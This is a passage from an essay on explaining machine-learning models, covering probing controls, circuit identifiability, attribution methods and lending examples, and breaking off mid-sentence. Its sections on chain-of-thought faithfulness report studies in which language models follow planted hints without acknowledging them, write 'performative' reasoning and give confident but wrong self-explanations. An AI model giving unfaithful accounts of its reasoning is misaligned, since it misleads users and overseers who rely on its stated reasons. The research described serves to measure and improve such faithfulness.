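No layer of the trained model did significantly better on sentiment than the random copies, although the later layers came closer. Yet every layer did much better than guessing, which many researchers would have taken as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. When the probes were used to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

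Random networks do well when probed for sentiment because the input words carry a lot of the information, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can find information that the network received in its input and did not compute. It does not show that the trained layers lack information about sentiment.

Some probe results pass this control. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from a language model's activations for their names. The model's input representations already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had improved the predictions.

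Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept all of this, because they require a representation to do more than carry information, which is all that probes test for. Following work by Jacqueline Harding, they say that activations represent a property only if the activations carry information about it, the network uses that information, and changing the activations can make the network process an input as if it had the property when it doesn't.

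### What a realist needs to show

None of these results implies that networks lack a true mechanism. At the level of weights and architecture, a network has only one mechanism, and researchers have full access to it. A shorter description that people can understand may not be unique. When several descriptions fit, the tests may be inadequate, as they were for the network with two routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats identifiability as a requirement for claiming to have found the true algorithm, which realists can accept without giving up their view.

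Realists can respond by running more interventions. Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that pass them all perfectly, and in the loan example two extra tests left only one. In a large network, though, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

Interventions can also put a network into states that it never enters on its own. Units A and B always agree for real applicants, so setting only one of them to 1 is a little like scoring an applicant who couldn't exist. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this problem, in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions may activate dormant pathways and produce an explanation that misrepresents the mechanism at work. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation can still be useful for predicting and manipulating the network. That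 is a good defence of its usefulness, but a realist wants to know how the network works without intervention.

Another response is to choose between explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, such as simplicity, as scientists often do with theories that fit the data equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed such criteria for mechanistic interpretability. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject a different account. In the loan example, the two smallest circuits are both incomplete, so choosing by simplicity first would select an incomplete explanation. It is safer to compare simplicity only among explanations that have already passed the interventions.

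Realists can also argue that some apparently rival explanations are equivalent. Two researchers might describe the same activations using differently rotated axes, but their choice of axes wouldn't change anything about the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network predict the same result for every possible intervention, it seems reasonable to treat them as one explanation in two notations. This reply doesn't help with "only A" and "only B", because although exchanging the units is a symmetry of the network, the two explanations predict different results when someone changes one unit.

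A realist therefore needs an explanation that predicts both activations and intervention effects for inputs that weren't used to find it. The researcher should limit the complexity of the alignment map in advance, so that the map can't perform the computation attributed to the network, and should show that the same method does much worse on random networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think Nanda and colleagues' 2023 account of how a network does modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around as on a clock) may be explanatorily faithful. They admit that some other published explanations are less successful, and that the model's performance changes when researchers replace a part of the model with one of these explanations of it.

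If several explanations still pass, the researcher should report all of them. Whether the differences between them matter depends on the question. All three circuits in the loan example imply that homeowners get loans and other applicants do not, so a regulator who asks only who gets loans can use any of them. An engineer who removed unit A because of the "only A" explanation would expect the network to refuse everyone, but it would still approve homeowners through B.

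## Models that give reasons along with their answers

Unlike the lender's formula, a language model can take an applicant's question, such as whether rent matters, along with the loan application. It generates text one word or part of a word at a time, and might write that the loan is refused and then that the income was too low. If one system returns both the decision and the reason, explaining the decision may no longer look like a separate task.

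Whether explaining a model is a separate problem from predicting with it depends partly on the model's design. Models that give reasons along with their answers differ in what they compute the reason from, and in whether changing the reason would change the answer.

### Explanations learned from people

A supervisor can train a new loan officer by going through past applications and giving both the right decision and the reason for it, such as "insufficient salary". *TED* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) proposes training classifiers the same way. An ordinary training record pairs the features X with a label Y, and TED adds an explanation E. The simplest version merges each label with its explanation, so "refuse" becomes several classes, such as "refuse, insufficient salary" and "refuse, too much existing debt". Any standard learning algorithm can learn the merged classes, and a last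 step splits each prediction back into a decision and a reason.

The researchers tried this on tic-tac-toe, labelling each of 4,520 positions with a preferred move and one of four reasons, such as winning or blocking the opponent. A small neural network trained on the moves alone chose the preferred move in 96.5 per cent of test positions. When trained on the reasons as well, it chose the preferred move in 97.4 per cent and gave the right reason in 96.3 per cent. On about 10,000 loan records from FICO, adding reasons raised accuracy on the decision from 99.2 to 99.6 per cent, and the reasons were right 99.4 per cent of the time. The loan figures overstate how well the method works, because no human explanations existed for these records. The researchers instead took the reasons from two short rules and changed any recorded outcome that disagreed with the rules.

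In this design, the explanation depends on the applicant's features and on the reasons people gave in earlier cases. The decision does not depend on the explanation, because the classifier outputs both at once. An explanation counts as right if it matches the reason a person would have given, which may have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Suppose that loan officers refuse everyone whose payslips show a below-average income and record "low income" as the reason, but the classifier receives only the applicant's rent. It could learn to output "refuse, low income" whenever the rent is below average. If income and rent had a correlation of 0.8, the classifier would match the officers' decision and reason for about 80 per cent of applicants, even though every refusal would cite a feature it never received.

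Codella and colleagues would not count this as a failure of their method, since they aim to replicate a human expert's reasoning, not to probe the model's. A person wrote the reasons, so they suit applicants, and a regulator can get a complete list of the reasons the lender might give for a refusal. But testing these explanations against human labels can't show whether they are faithful to the classifier.

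### Rationales that come before the answer

A stricter design computes the answer from the explanation alone. Codella and colleagues mention text classifiers that select the smallest part of a text that is enough to trigger the classification, citing 2016 work by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola. For example, one network could select a few words from a loan application, and a second network could make the decision using only those words. The selected words, called a *rationale*, depend only on the application and the selecting network.

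The words left out can still affect which words the system selects. If the two networks learn together, the selecting network might pick the word "salary" when the rent is high and the word "address" when it is low, and the deciding network might learn to approve when it receives one word and refuse when it receives the other. The rationale would then be a code for a decision that the selecting network had already made. An applicant who saw the word "address" would learn exactly what the deciding network used, but not that the rent had mattered.

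A language model can write a rationale instead of selecting one. Text that a model writes before its answer is called a *chain of thought*. The model computes each new word from all the text so far, so the answer can depend on the reasoning. But that text also includes the original question, so the model can answer from the question alone.

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. According to the review of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), such tests suggest that reasoning may not be faithful, especially in larger models. It tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to do the task. For instance, a model may need written intermediate steps to multiply two long numbers but not to name a capital city. The review also cites a 2026 finding that reasoning can be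 "performative", meaning that a model keeps writing it long after the answer is fixed.

A model's written reasoning can determine its answer and still misdescribe why it gave that answer. For example, a language model might write "the income is too low" whenever an applicant's rent is low, and then refuse the loan. If someone replaced that sentence with "the income is high enough", the model would approve the loan, so the sentence does affect the decision. But the model wrote the sentence because of the rent, which its reasoning doesn't mention.

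A user can also ask a language model for its reasons after it has answered. The explanation then depends on the model, the original question, the answer and the wording of the request, but the answer can't depend on the explanation because the answer came first. The explanation can still be true, just as a person can correctly explain a lender's formula after the lender has used it. A test of faithfulness therefore has to compare the stated reason with what influenced the answer, whether the model gave the reason before or after answering.

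### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The best-known tests alter the prompt in a way likely to change the model's answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models followed this pattern when answering new questions. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the pattern.

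Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* added hints to questions for models that reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes six kinds of hint based on that study. The prompt might claim that a Stanford professor favours answer C, that the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation, or that someone obtained C from the answer key without permission. The hinted answer in *Lie to Me* is always wrong.

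Researchers put the same question to the model with and without the hint. If adding the hint changes the answer to C, they check the reasoning for an acknowledgment that the hint influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when models used the hints, only a minority of their reasoning traces contained this acknowledgment.

Such an omission does not always mean that the reasoning is false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an objection by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that when a model can use only a limited number of words, leaving out an influential cue may make its account incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair defence of what the reasoning includes, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to know why the model chose C, because the omitted hint is the reason.

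Newer models are less often swayed by planted cues, so the test catches fewer cases, and no standard replacement exists. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate faithfulness differently.

### Predicting a model from its stated reasons

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to a range of similar cases. The test does not require the model to be misled. By contrast, in the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the hint test scores an explanation on a single query, which is whether the answer would change without the hint.

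They turned the records in seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. A model answered and explained its answer. Another model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer a case that differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

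gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. A gain of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor.

The researchers tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The conclusion was the same when they received the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

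However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle implies going straight on in both cases, so it can't explain why the choice changed. The gain was lowest on these dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent on average, and highest on a diabetes dataset, at 42.8 per cent.

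Some of the shortfall arises because a language model can give different answers to the same question. But a predictor that always chose the most likely answer of Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, would have achieved a gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent from the model's explanations. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Across five model families, a model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning a model can draw on information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

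Models' own explanations had a consistent advantage, but explanations substituted from other models kept roughly 90 per cent of the gain. Most of the benefit to the predictors therefore came from reasons that another capable model would give for the same answer. Those reasons may also be true of the original model, since models that learn from similar text may come to use similar criteria.

### Explanation as a training task

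The models in these tests had no special training in describing themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They write the correct explanation as T(M, q), where M is the model to be explained and q is a question about it. This is very close to the function view. It means that the training data for explanation come from experiments on M, not from the world that M makes predictions about.

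They used three kinds of experiment to find the correct explanations.

- For an internal feature, they searched for the description that best predicted which words activate it.
- For an activation, they used interchange interventions. For example, they might run the model on "Paris is the capital of" with an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the output changed from France to Italy.
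- For a part of the prompt, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question and recorded whether and how the answer changed.

They then trained a copy of the model to be explained, and a different model, to give these results when asked. In the feature task, the model to be explained was Llama-3.1-8B and the different model was Qwen3-8B. In the other tasks, the two switched roles. The scores below are out of 100.

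| Question | Same model, untrained | Same model, trained | Other model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this feature respond to? | 40.1 | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| What would replacing this activation do? | 5.0 | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| What would removing the hint do? | 8.9 | 83.4 | 58.1 |

The scores before training suggest that a system can produce answers without being able to explain them. Untrained, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change on only 8.6 per cent of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it changed on about half. Training greatly improved the scores on every task, and a model was always better at explaining itself than the other model was at explaining it.

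That advantage may have a more ordinary explanation than "privileged access" suggests. On the feature task, an earlier version of Llama did as well as the model itself, scoring 77.0. A much larger Llama model scored only 63.9, but reached 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Similar internal representations therefore seem to matter more than being the same model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this pattern follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own representations while any other model has to learn to read them. On the hint task, a copy can also succeed simply by processing the question as the original would and reporting the answer it reaches without the hint.

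Li and colleagues trained only the copy that gives the explanations and left the original unchanged. So what they call self-explanation is, strictly speaking, a trained copy explaining the original model.

### Natural behaviour instead of planted hints

The effect of a hint is easy to explain because everyone knows in advance what might have changed the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. An automated investigator tested whether the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the error by renaming them "a" and "b". The error then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

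Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The training also worked for hints, which the training data had not targeted. The trained Qwen3-8B correctly reported an influence in 82 per cent of the cases where a user's opinion had changed its judgement of a dispute, and wrongly reported one in 9 per cent of the cases where there was none. Before training, it had reported an influence in every case.

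Karvonen and colleagues then repeated the comparison between models, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about each model's behaviour. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage with the same two models, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or more varied tasks may need more training data before it appears. Other studies also disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another in which models estimated the randomness setting used to generate their own text no better than they estimated other models' settings.

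Answering yes or no about a proposed edit is much easier than saying, unprompted, what caused a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give full explanations. These helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. This matters for applicants, who usually don't know which cause to ask about.

### Whether joint production makes the separation artificial

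Treating answering and explaining as two tasks may seem artificial if the same computation produces both the answer and the explanation. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Introspective Coupling*. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint, then trained the same model to report these changes. They also added a penalty to keep its ordinary answers close to the original ones. Training still altered some answers, so some of the explanations the model was learning from became out of date.

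Where the model's old and new behaviour differed, its explanations usually matched the new behaviour instead of repeating the outdated explanations. They did so 79 per cent of the time on the hint questions, 82 per cent for moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63 per cent for refusals of requests. When the training labels came from Llama, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53 per cent of cases, the explanations were less accurate overall but still followed the model's own behaviour.

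Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one run to another at many places in the network. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the model explains its answer by reusing the computation that produced it, rather than through a separate mechanism.

The same study gives the best reason to doubt that an explanation is accurate just because it comes from the same network as the answer. When the researchers left out the penalty, one network still produced both, but its explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour, and the correlation fell to 0.53. Similarly, a classifier that received only rent could still give "low income" as its reason. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures also came from the system that made the choice, but that alone doesn't show that the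 principle explains the choice.

Evidence that training on reasons improves answers, such as the small rise in accuracy at tic-tac-toe, also favours producing answers and reasons together, because it suggests that what a model learns from one task can help with the other. The two tasks still have different tests of success, since a model can follow a misleading hint to a wrong answer and correctly report that it did so. Guo and colleagues had to run the model without the hint to check whether its explanation was true, and the correctness of either answer didn't matter for that check.

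Their result covers narrow tasks, and the researchers trained and tested each model on one kind of cue. A stronger case for joint production would need explanations that match a model's behaviour across many kinds of question, including questions where nobody has suggested a cause. The explanations would also need to match the behaviour of models that have been rewarded for hiding their reasons. Mayne and colleagues gave models no clear incentive to misreport, so their tests leave open whether faithful explanations would remain faithful under such an incentive.

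## Errors the separation prevents and errors it invites

An applicant who is refused a loan can receive an accurate explanation of the lender's model and still draw a false conclusion from it. Treating explanation as a separate problem helps catch such mistakes, because people can then ask which model and data an explanation came from and which question it answers. This separation can also do harm, because it allows people to build a model without considering how anyone will explain it.

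### Reading the model as a description of the world

Suppose that repayment depends only on an applicant's basic pay, z. The lender's records don't list basic pay. They list total salary, which is basic pay plus an allowance, d, for living in an expensive city, and they also list the allowance separately. Basic pay and the allowance are independent. If we measure each quantity from its average, then

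x1 = z + d (salary)

x2 = d (allowance)

y = z (repayment)

The best predictor is f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2, which recovers z exactly. The model subtracts the allowance only to remove the part of salary that has nothing to do with repaying a loan. The allowance is independent of repayment, but its weight is −1, the same size as the weight on salary, so someone reading the formula might wrongly conclude that people with large allowances are worse borrowers.

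A feature like this is called a *suppressor variable*. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same equations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may still use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusually high.

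The allowance carries no information about repayment by itself but adds a lot once salary is known, unlike rent in the original loan example, which adds nothing once income is known. If z and d each have variance 1, the best linear prediction from salary alone has a mean squared error of 0.5, and adding the allowance reduces it to 0.

The weight of −1 correctly describes how f behaves if the allowance entered into the model rises by 1 and the salary entered stays the same, in which case the score falls by 1. Finding out whether people with larger allowances repay less requires data on allowances and repayment, and in this case they do not. Predicting what would happen if an employer raised someone's allowance requires knowing how salaries are determined, which is not in the formula. Here, the person's salary would rise by the same amount as the allowance, so neither their score nor their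 ability to repay would change.

Haufe and colleagues propose testing attribution methods for the *statistical association property*, which a method has if every feature it gives non-zero importance is statistically associated with the outcome. They report that permutation importance, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all lack it. Interpretable models have the same problem, even one as simple as f = x1 − x2. The same formula could also describe a lender's model that subtracts debt payments from income, where the two features are independent of each other and both affect repayment. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing something about the data.

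This criticism is right about anyone who uses attributions to discover what causes a disease or a default. But the model does use the allowance, so giving it a non-zero number is accurate, and a developer who deleted it as irrelevant would make the predictions worse. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), from the same research group, found that many popular methods performed poorly in a benchmark. The benchmark defined an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the outcome, so a method that describes what the model uses was bound to score lower.

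Haufe and colleagues recommend methods such as Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. Pattern gives the allowance 0 because the allowance is uncorrelated with the score. But for the lender that scores by income alone, it would give rent 0.8, even though the formula doesn't use rent. Pattern therefore suits questions about associations in the data, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which inputs the lender uses.

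### Judging an explanation by whether it looks right

People often check an explanation against what they already believe. Haufe and colleagues describe a radiologist who is likely to trust a model's cancer diagnosis after learning that the model relied on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous. If the explainer highlights something else, the radiologist may dismiss the model.

This inference compares the explanation with the radiologist's knowledge of cancer, not with the model. If the highlighted patch looks wrong, the model may be relying on the wrong thing, the explainer may have misdescribed a good model, or the model may use a real pattern that the radiologist doesn't know about. In the blood pressure example, a doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease could reject a good model for using age. Another doctor might trust the explanation and wrongly conclude that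 age is a risk factor.

An explanation can also look right for a model that has learned nothing. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on breast cancer data until it was 96 per cent accurate, then trained the same classifier on random labels. In the cases they show, it is hard to tell the two apart from their SHAP explanations, so a doctor who found an explanation sensible could be looking at one from the useless classifier. Their examples don't establish how often this happens.

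An explanation function takes the model f as an input, so whether an explanation is faithful depends on f. Testing this requires changing or querying f and checking whether the explanation still fits. A reader would find the same explanation equally plausible whichever model it came from, so its plausibility does not show that it is faithful. For the same reason, the sensible-sounding reasons a language model gives need to be tested against its behaviour.

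Experiments with users are valuable for other purposes, but they do not avoid this difficulty. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve people's joint performance with the AI system, and in which the trust that explanations produced was unrelated to how well the system performed. A lender that surveyed its applicants about which explanations they liked would still have to run the model to learn whether those explanations were true.

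A faithful explanation can still be misread as a claim about the world. A common test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation ranks as important and checks whether the model's performance falls. Removing the allowance makes the lender's predictions worse, so an attribution that gives the allowance weight passes the test. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in the test. It seems fairer to expect the test only to check the explanation against the model, which it does, and not to identify what causes repayment.

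### Putting accuracy and interpretability on one scale

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin says that belief in a universal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability has led many researchers not to try building an interpretable model. Some charts of machine learning methods show this trade-off as a single curve, with accurate but opaque neural networks at one end and readable but less accurate decision trees at the other. Rudin reprints one from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and calls it fictional.

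Accuracy measures how well f matches the outcomes, while interpretability concerns how easily a person can answer questions from f. A model can be easy to read and still inaccurate, like the lender's rule of approving even application numbers. A network with random weights is no more accurate than that rule and is also hard to read. Murdoch and colleagues (2019), in another paper called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose separate criteria for how well a model predicts, how well an interpretation describes the model, and how relevant the interpretation is to its audience.

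There can still be a trade-off in a particular case. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain when to expect one. They treat interpretability as a restriction: instead of searching a whole class of models H, the learner searches only the subset H_I that people consider interpretable. In either case, the expected error of the model it finds has two parts:

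error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error, which corresponds to bias in Shmueli's formula, is the error of the best model in the class. Restricting the class from H to H_I can never reduce it, because every model in H_I is also in H. The estimation error, like variance, comes from having a limited sample, and a smaller class usually reduces it. Restriction therefore reduces accuracy only if it raises the approximation error by more than it lowers the estimation error.

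Suppose the best model of any kind misclassifies 10 per cent of applicants, and the best short rule list misclassifies 12 per cent.

| Records and class of model | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few records, any model | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| Few records, short rule lists | 12% | 1% | 13% |
| Many records, any model | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Many records, short rule lists | 12% | 0.1% | 12.1% |

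Requiring a readable model improves the lender's accuracy when it has few records but lowers it by 1.6 percentage points when it has many. If the best rule list had been as accurate as the best model of any kind, the requirement would not have lowered accuracy however many records the lender had. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) likewise states that a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

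How much accuracy a lender loses by requiring a readable model depends on which readable models it allows. Suppose two independent features each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product. The additive model with the smallest squared error predicts 0 for everyone, because neither feature by itself gives any information about the outcome. A decision tree with two levels of tests predicts the outcome perfectly. So an analyst who had tried only additive models might wrongly conclude that this problem needs a black box.

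Readable models may also take more computation to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Even when such a rule fits the data perfectly, no efficient method can always find a good one, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. An efficient method does exist if the learner may return a much longer formula instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which explicitly look for sparse models took significantly longer to train. The ranking of methods was fairly stable for predicting numbers, but for classification the best method depended on the dataset, and measures of a dataset's complexity did not help predict which one it would be.

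Recent comparisons of interpretable models with black boxes mostly support Rudin for data in tables. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), a kind of generalised additive model, had the best average rank, 2.75, followed by LightGBM at 2.80 and XGBoost at 3.20, which both combine many trees. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM was slightly ahead, with an AUC of 0.909 against 0.908 for the EBM.

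But the more compact models the paper introduces had AUCs 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on average than these three. So although a readable model matched the black boxes, someone who needs a model that fits on a page may still have to give up some accuracy. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) likewise found that an EBM ranked above XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets, although it describes a remaining gap between interpretable models and black boxes.

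Other evidence is mixed, as Dziugaite and colleagues would predict. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-development tasks in which the main transparent model trailed the best ensemble's accuracy by less than 5 per cent on average. It also describes public policy research that found no direct trade-off, and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models compete well with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy where the outcome depends on interactions among many features. These results don't carry over to images or text. Rudin herself accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, though she thinks some forms of interpretability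 are possible there without losing accuracy.

### Inferring fairness or irrelevance from a zero

A feature with an attribution of 0 can still affect the prediction, though the 0 is easy to read as "this feature made no difference". Suppose a lender's score is income minus a tenth of rent, and an applicant pays exactly the average rent. If the explainer compares the applicant with all the others, using independent draws, rent gets 0 because it equals the comparison group's average. The applicant could still raise their score by moving somewhere cheaper.

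The mistake is more serious when the feature is protected. Suppose a lender deducts one point from every woman's score, and its explainer compares each woman only with other women. Everyone in the comparison has the same deduction, so sex gets an attribution of 0 for every woman the lender refuses, and the explanations show no sign of the discrimination. If the explainer had compared each woman with all applicants, half of whom were women, sex would have got an attribution of −0.5.

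Even a correct finding that the formula does not use sex does not show that the model meets demographic parity. A lender that looks only at income, for instance, might approve 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women.

A large weight on a protected attribute does not show that a model is unfair, either. Suppose two groups are equally able on average, but a flaw in an aptitude test makes members of one group score 5 points lower than equally able members of the other. An employer's model adds 5 points to the disadvantaged group's scores. The protected attribute therefore has a large weight, and most methods would give it a large attribution, but the weight removes the test's bias from the predictions. If the employer deleted the attribute to make the model look fair, the bias would return. A law that prohibits any use of the attribute would still rule this model out, and the weight would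 be the right evidence that the model breaks that law. Haufe and colleagues also use a hiring example to argue that a non-zero weight on a protected attribute does not show whether the model exploits the attribute or cancels its influence.

All of these errors come from answering one question with the answer to another. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* lists the inference from zero attribution to fairness as an invalid reading, and recommends calculating a fairness measure directly, since such measures already exist. Explanations may still help a developer find out why a model is unfair, and dividing the work this way seems right. The approval rates for men and women show that the income rule treats the groups differently, and an explanation can then show the developer that income is responsible.

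### Treating every disagreement as a mistake

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had found that the methods disagreed. They counted two explanations as disagreeing when the top features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They were not worried about differences in the numbers themselves, which nearly all of them considered incomparable between methods.

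Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Stricter versions require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The researchers compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for several defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, agreement on rank was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions of the image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, was 0.001.

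Two explanation methods can rank features differently and both be correct, because they can measure different things. Suppose a lender's score is income plus twice savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and an applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 1. The gradient is 1 for income and 2 for savings, so savings rank first. An extra £10,000 of savings would raise the score more than an extra £10,000 of income. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's value gives 3 for income and 2 for savings, so income ranks first because it contributes more to the applicant's current score. The two methods have different top features, so their feature agreement at k = 1 is 0.

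Krishna and colleagues report results that fit this account better than they acknowledge. In every model they trained on the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. For a linear model, SmoothGrad is exactly the gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero is exactly the gradient times the input. So the methods fell into groups according to what they measure. One of the models was a logistic regression, which is simple enough that difficulty in approximating it can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

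Krishna and colleagues suggest that explanation methods may disagree more about complex models because each method then produces a different false explanation. This may be partly right, since the methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about the logistic regression. To test whether a disagreement involves an error, one can hold the model, the reference data and the question fixed. If two explanations still differ, at least one is wrong. This is the case, for example, when two runs of SHAP give different explanations only because of their random samples. Without checking these conditions, one cannot conclude from a low agreement score that an explanation is wrong.

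Users rarely check whether an explanation method answers the question they are asking. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people who worked in industry or universities, and asked how they dealt with disagreements. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing. A lender's analyst who picks SHAP out of habit may report a correct number that doesn't answer the applicant's question.

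### Explanation as an afterthought

The separation has helped to expose errors, but it may encourage the worse error of leaving explanation until after the model is built. A company that treats explaining a model as a separate problem from building it can give the problems to different teams, train the most accurate network it can, and ask for explanations just before release. By then, it is hard to reverse the choices that make the network difficult to explain. Rudin adds that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, and that standard software offers little support for those methods.

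A separate explainer can also make an opaque model seem acceptable where it should not be. Bordt, Finck and colleagues note that some researchers have proposed post-hoc methods as a way to satisfy the law, because these methods don't limit a model's complexity or require its owner to disclose it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and a non-binding passage mentions a right to an explanation. The AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote, required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that such rules are meant to build justified trust and to help people act, for example by contesting a refusal, and that an explanation serves either purpose only if it is true. An applicant who receives a convincing but false explanation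 might accept a refusal they had good grounds to contest.

These are strong objections to how organisations use the separation, but weaker objections to the separation itself. Auditing is a different job from bookkeeping, but a company should still keep careful books rather than leave the auditor to sort them out. A lender that knows it will have to explain its decisions has a reason to consider explanation before choosing a predictor, and the results on tabular data suggest that it will often find a readable one that is accurate enough.

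### Who chooses the question and the data

The most serious objection concerns adversarial settings, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan would prefer an explanation that the customer can't challenge. If an explanation depends on which question is asked and which data are used, whoever chooses them can get a favourable answer without lying.

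Suppose that a lender requires an income of 1.5 from men and 2 from women, and refuses a woman whose income is 1.7. Two counterfactuals are true:

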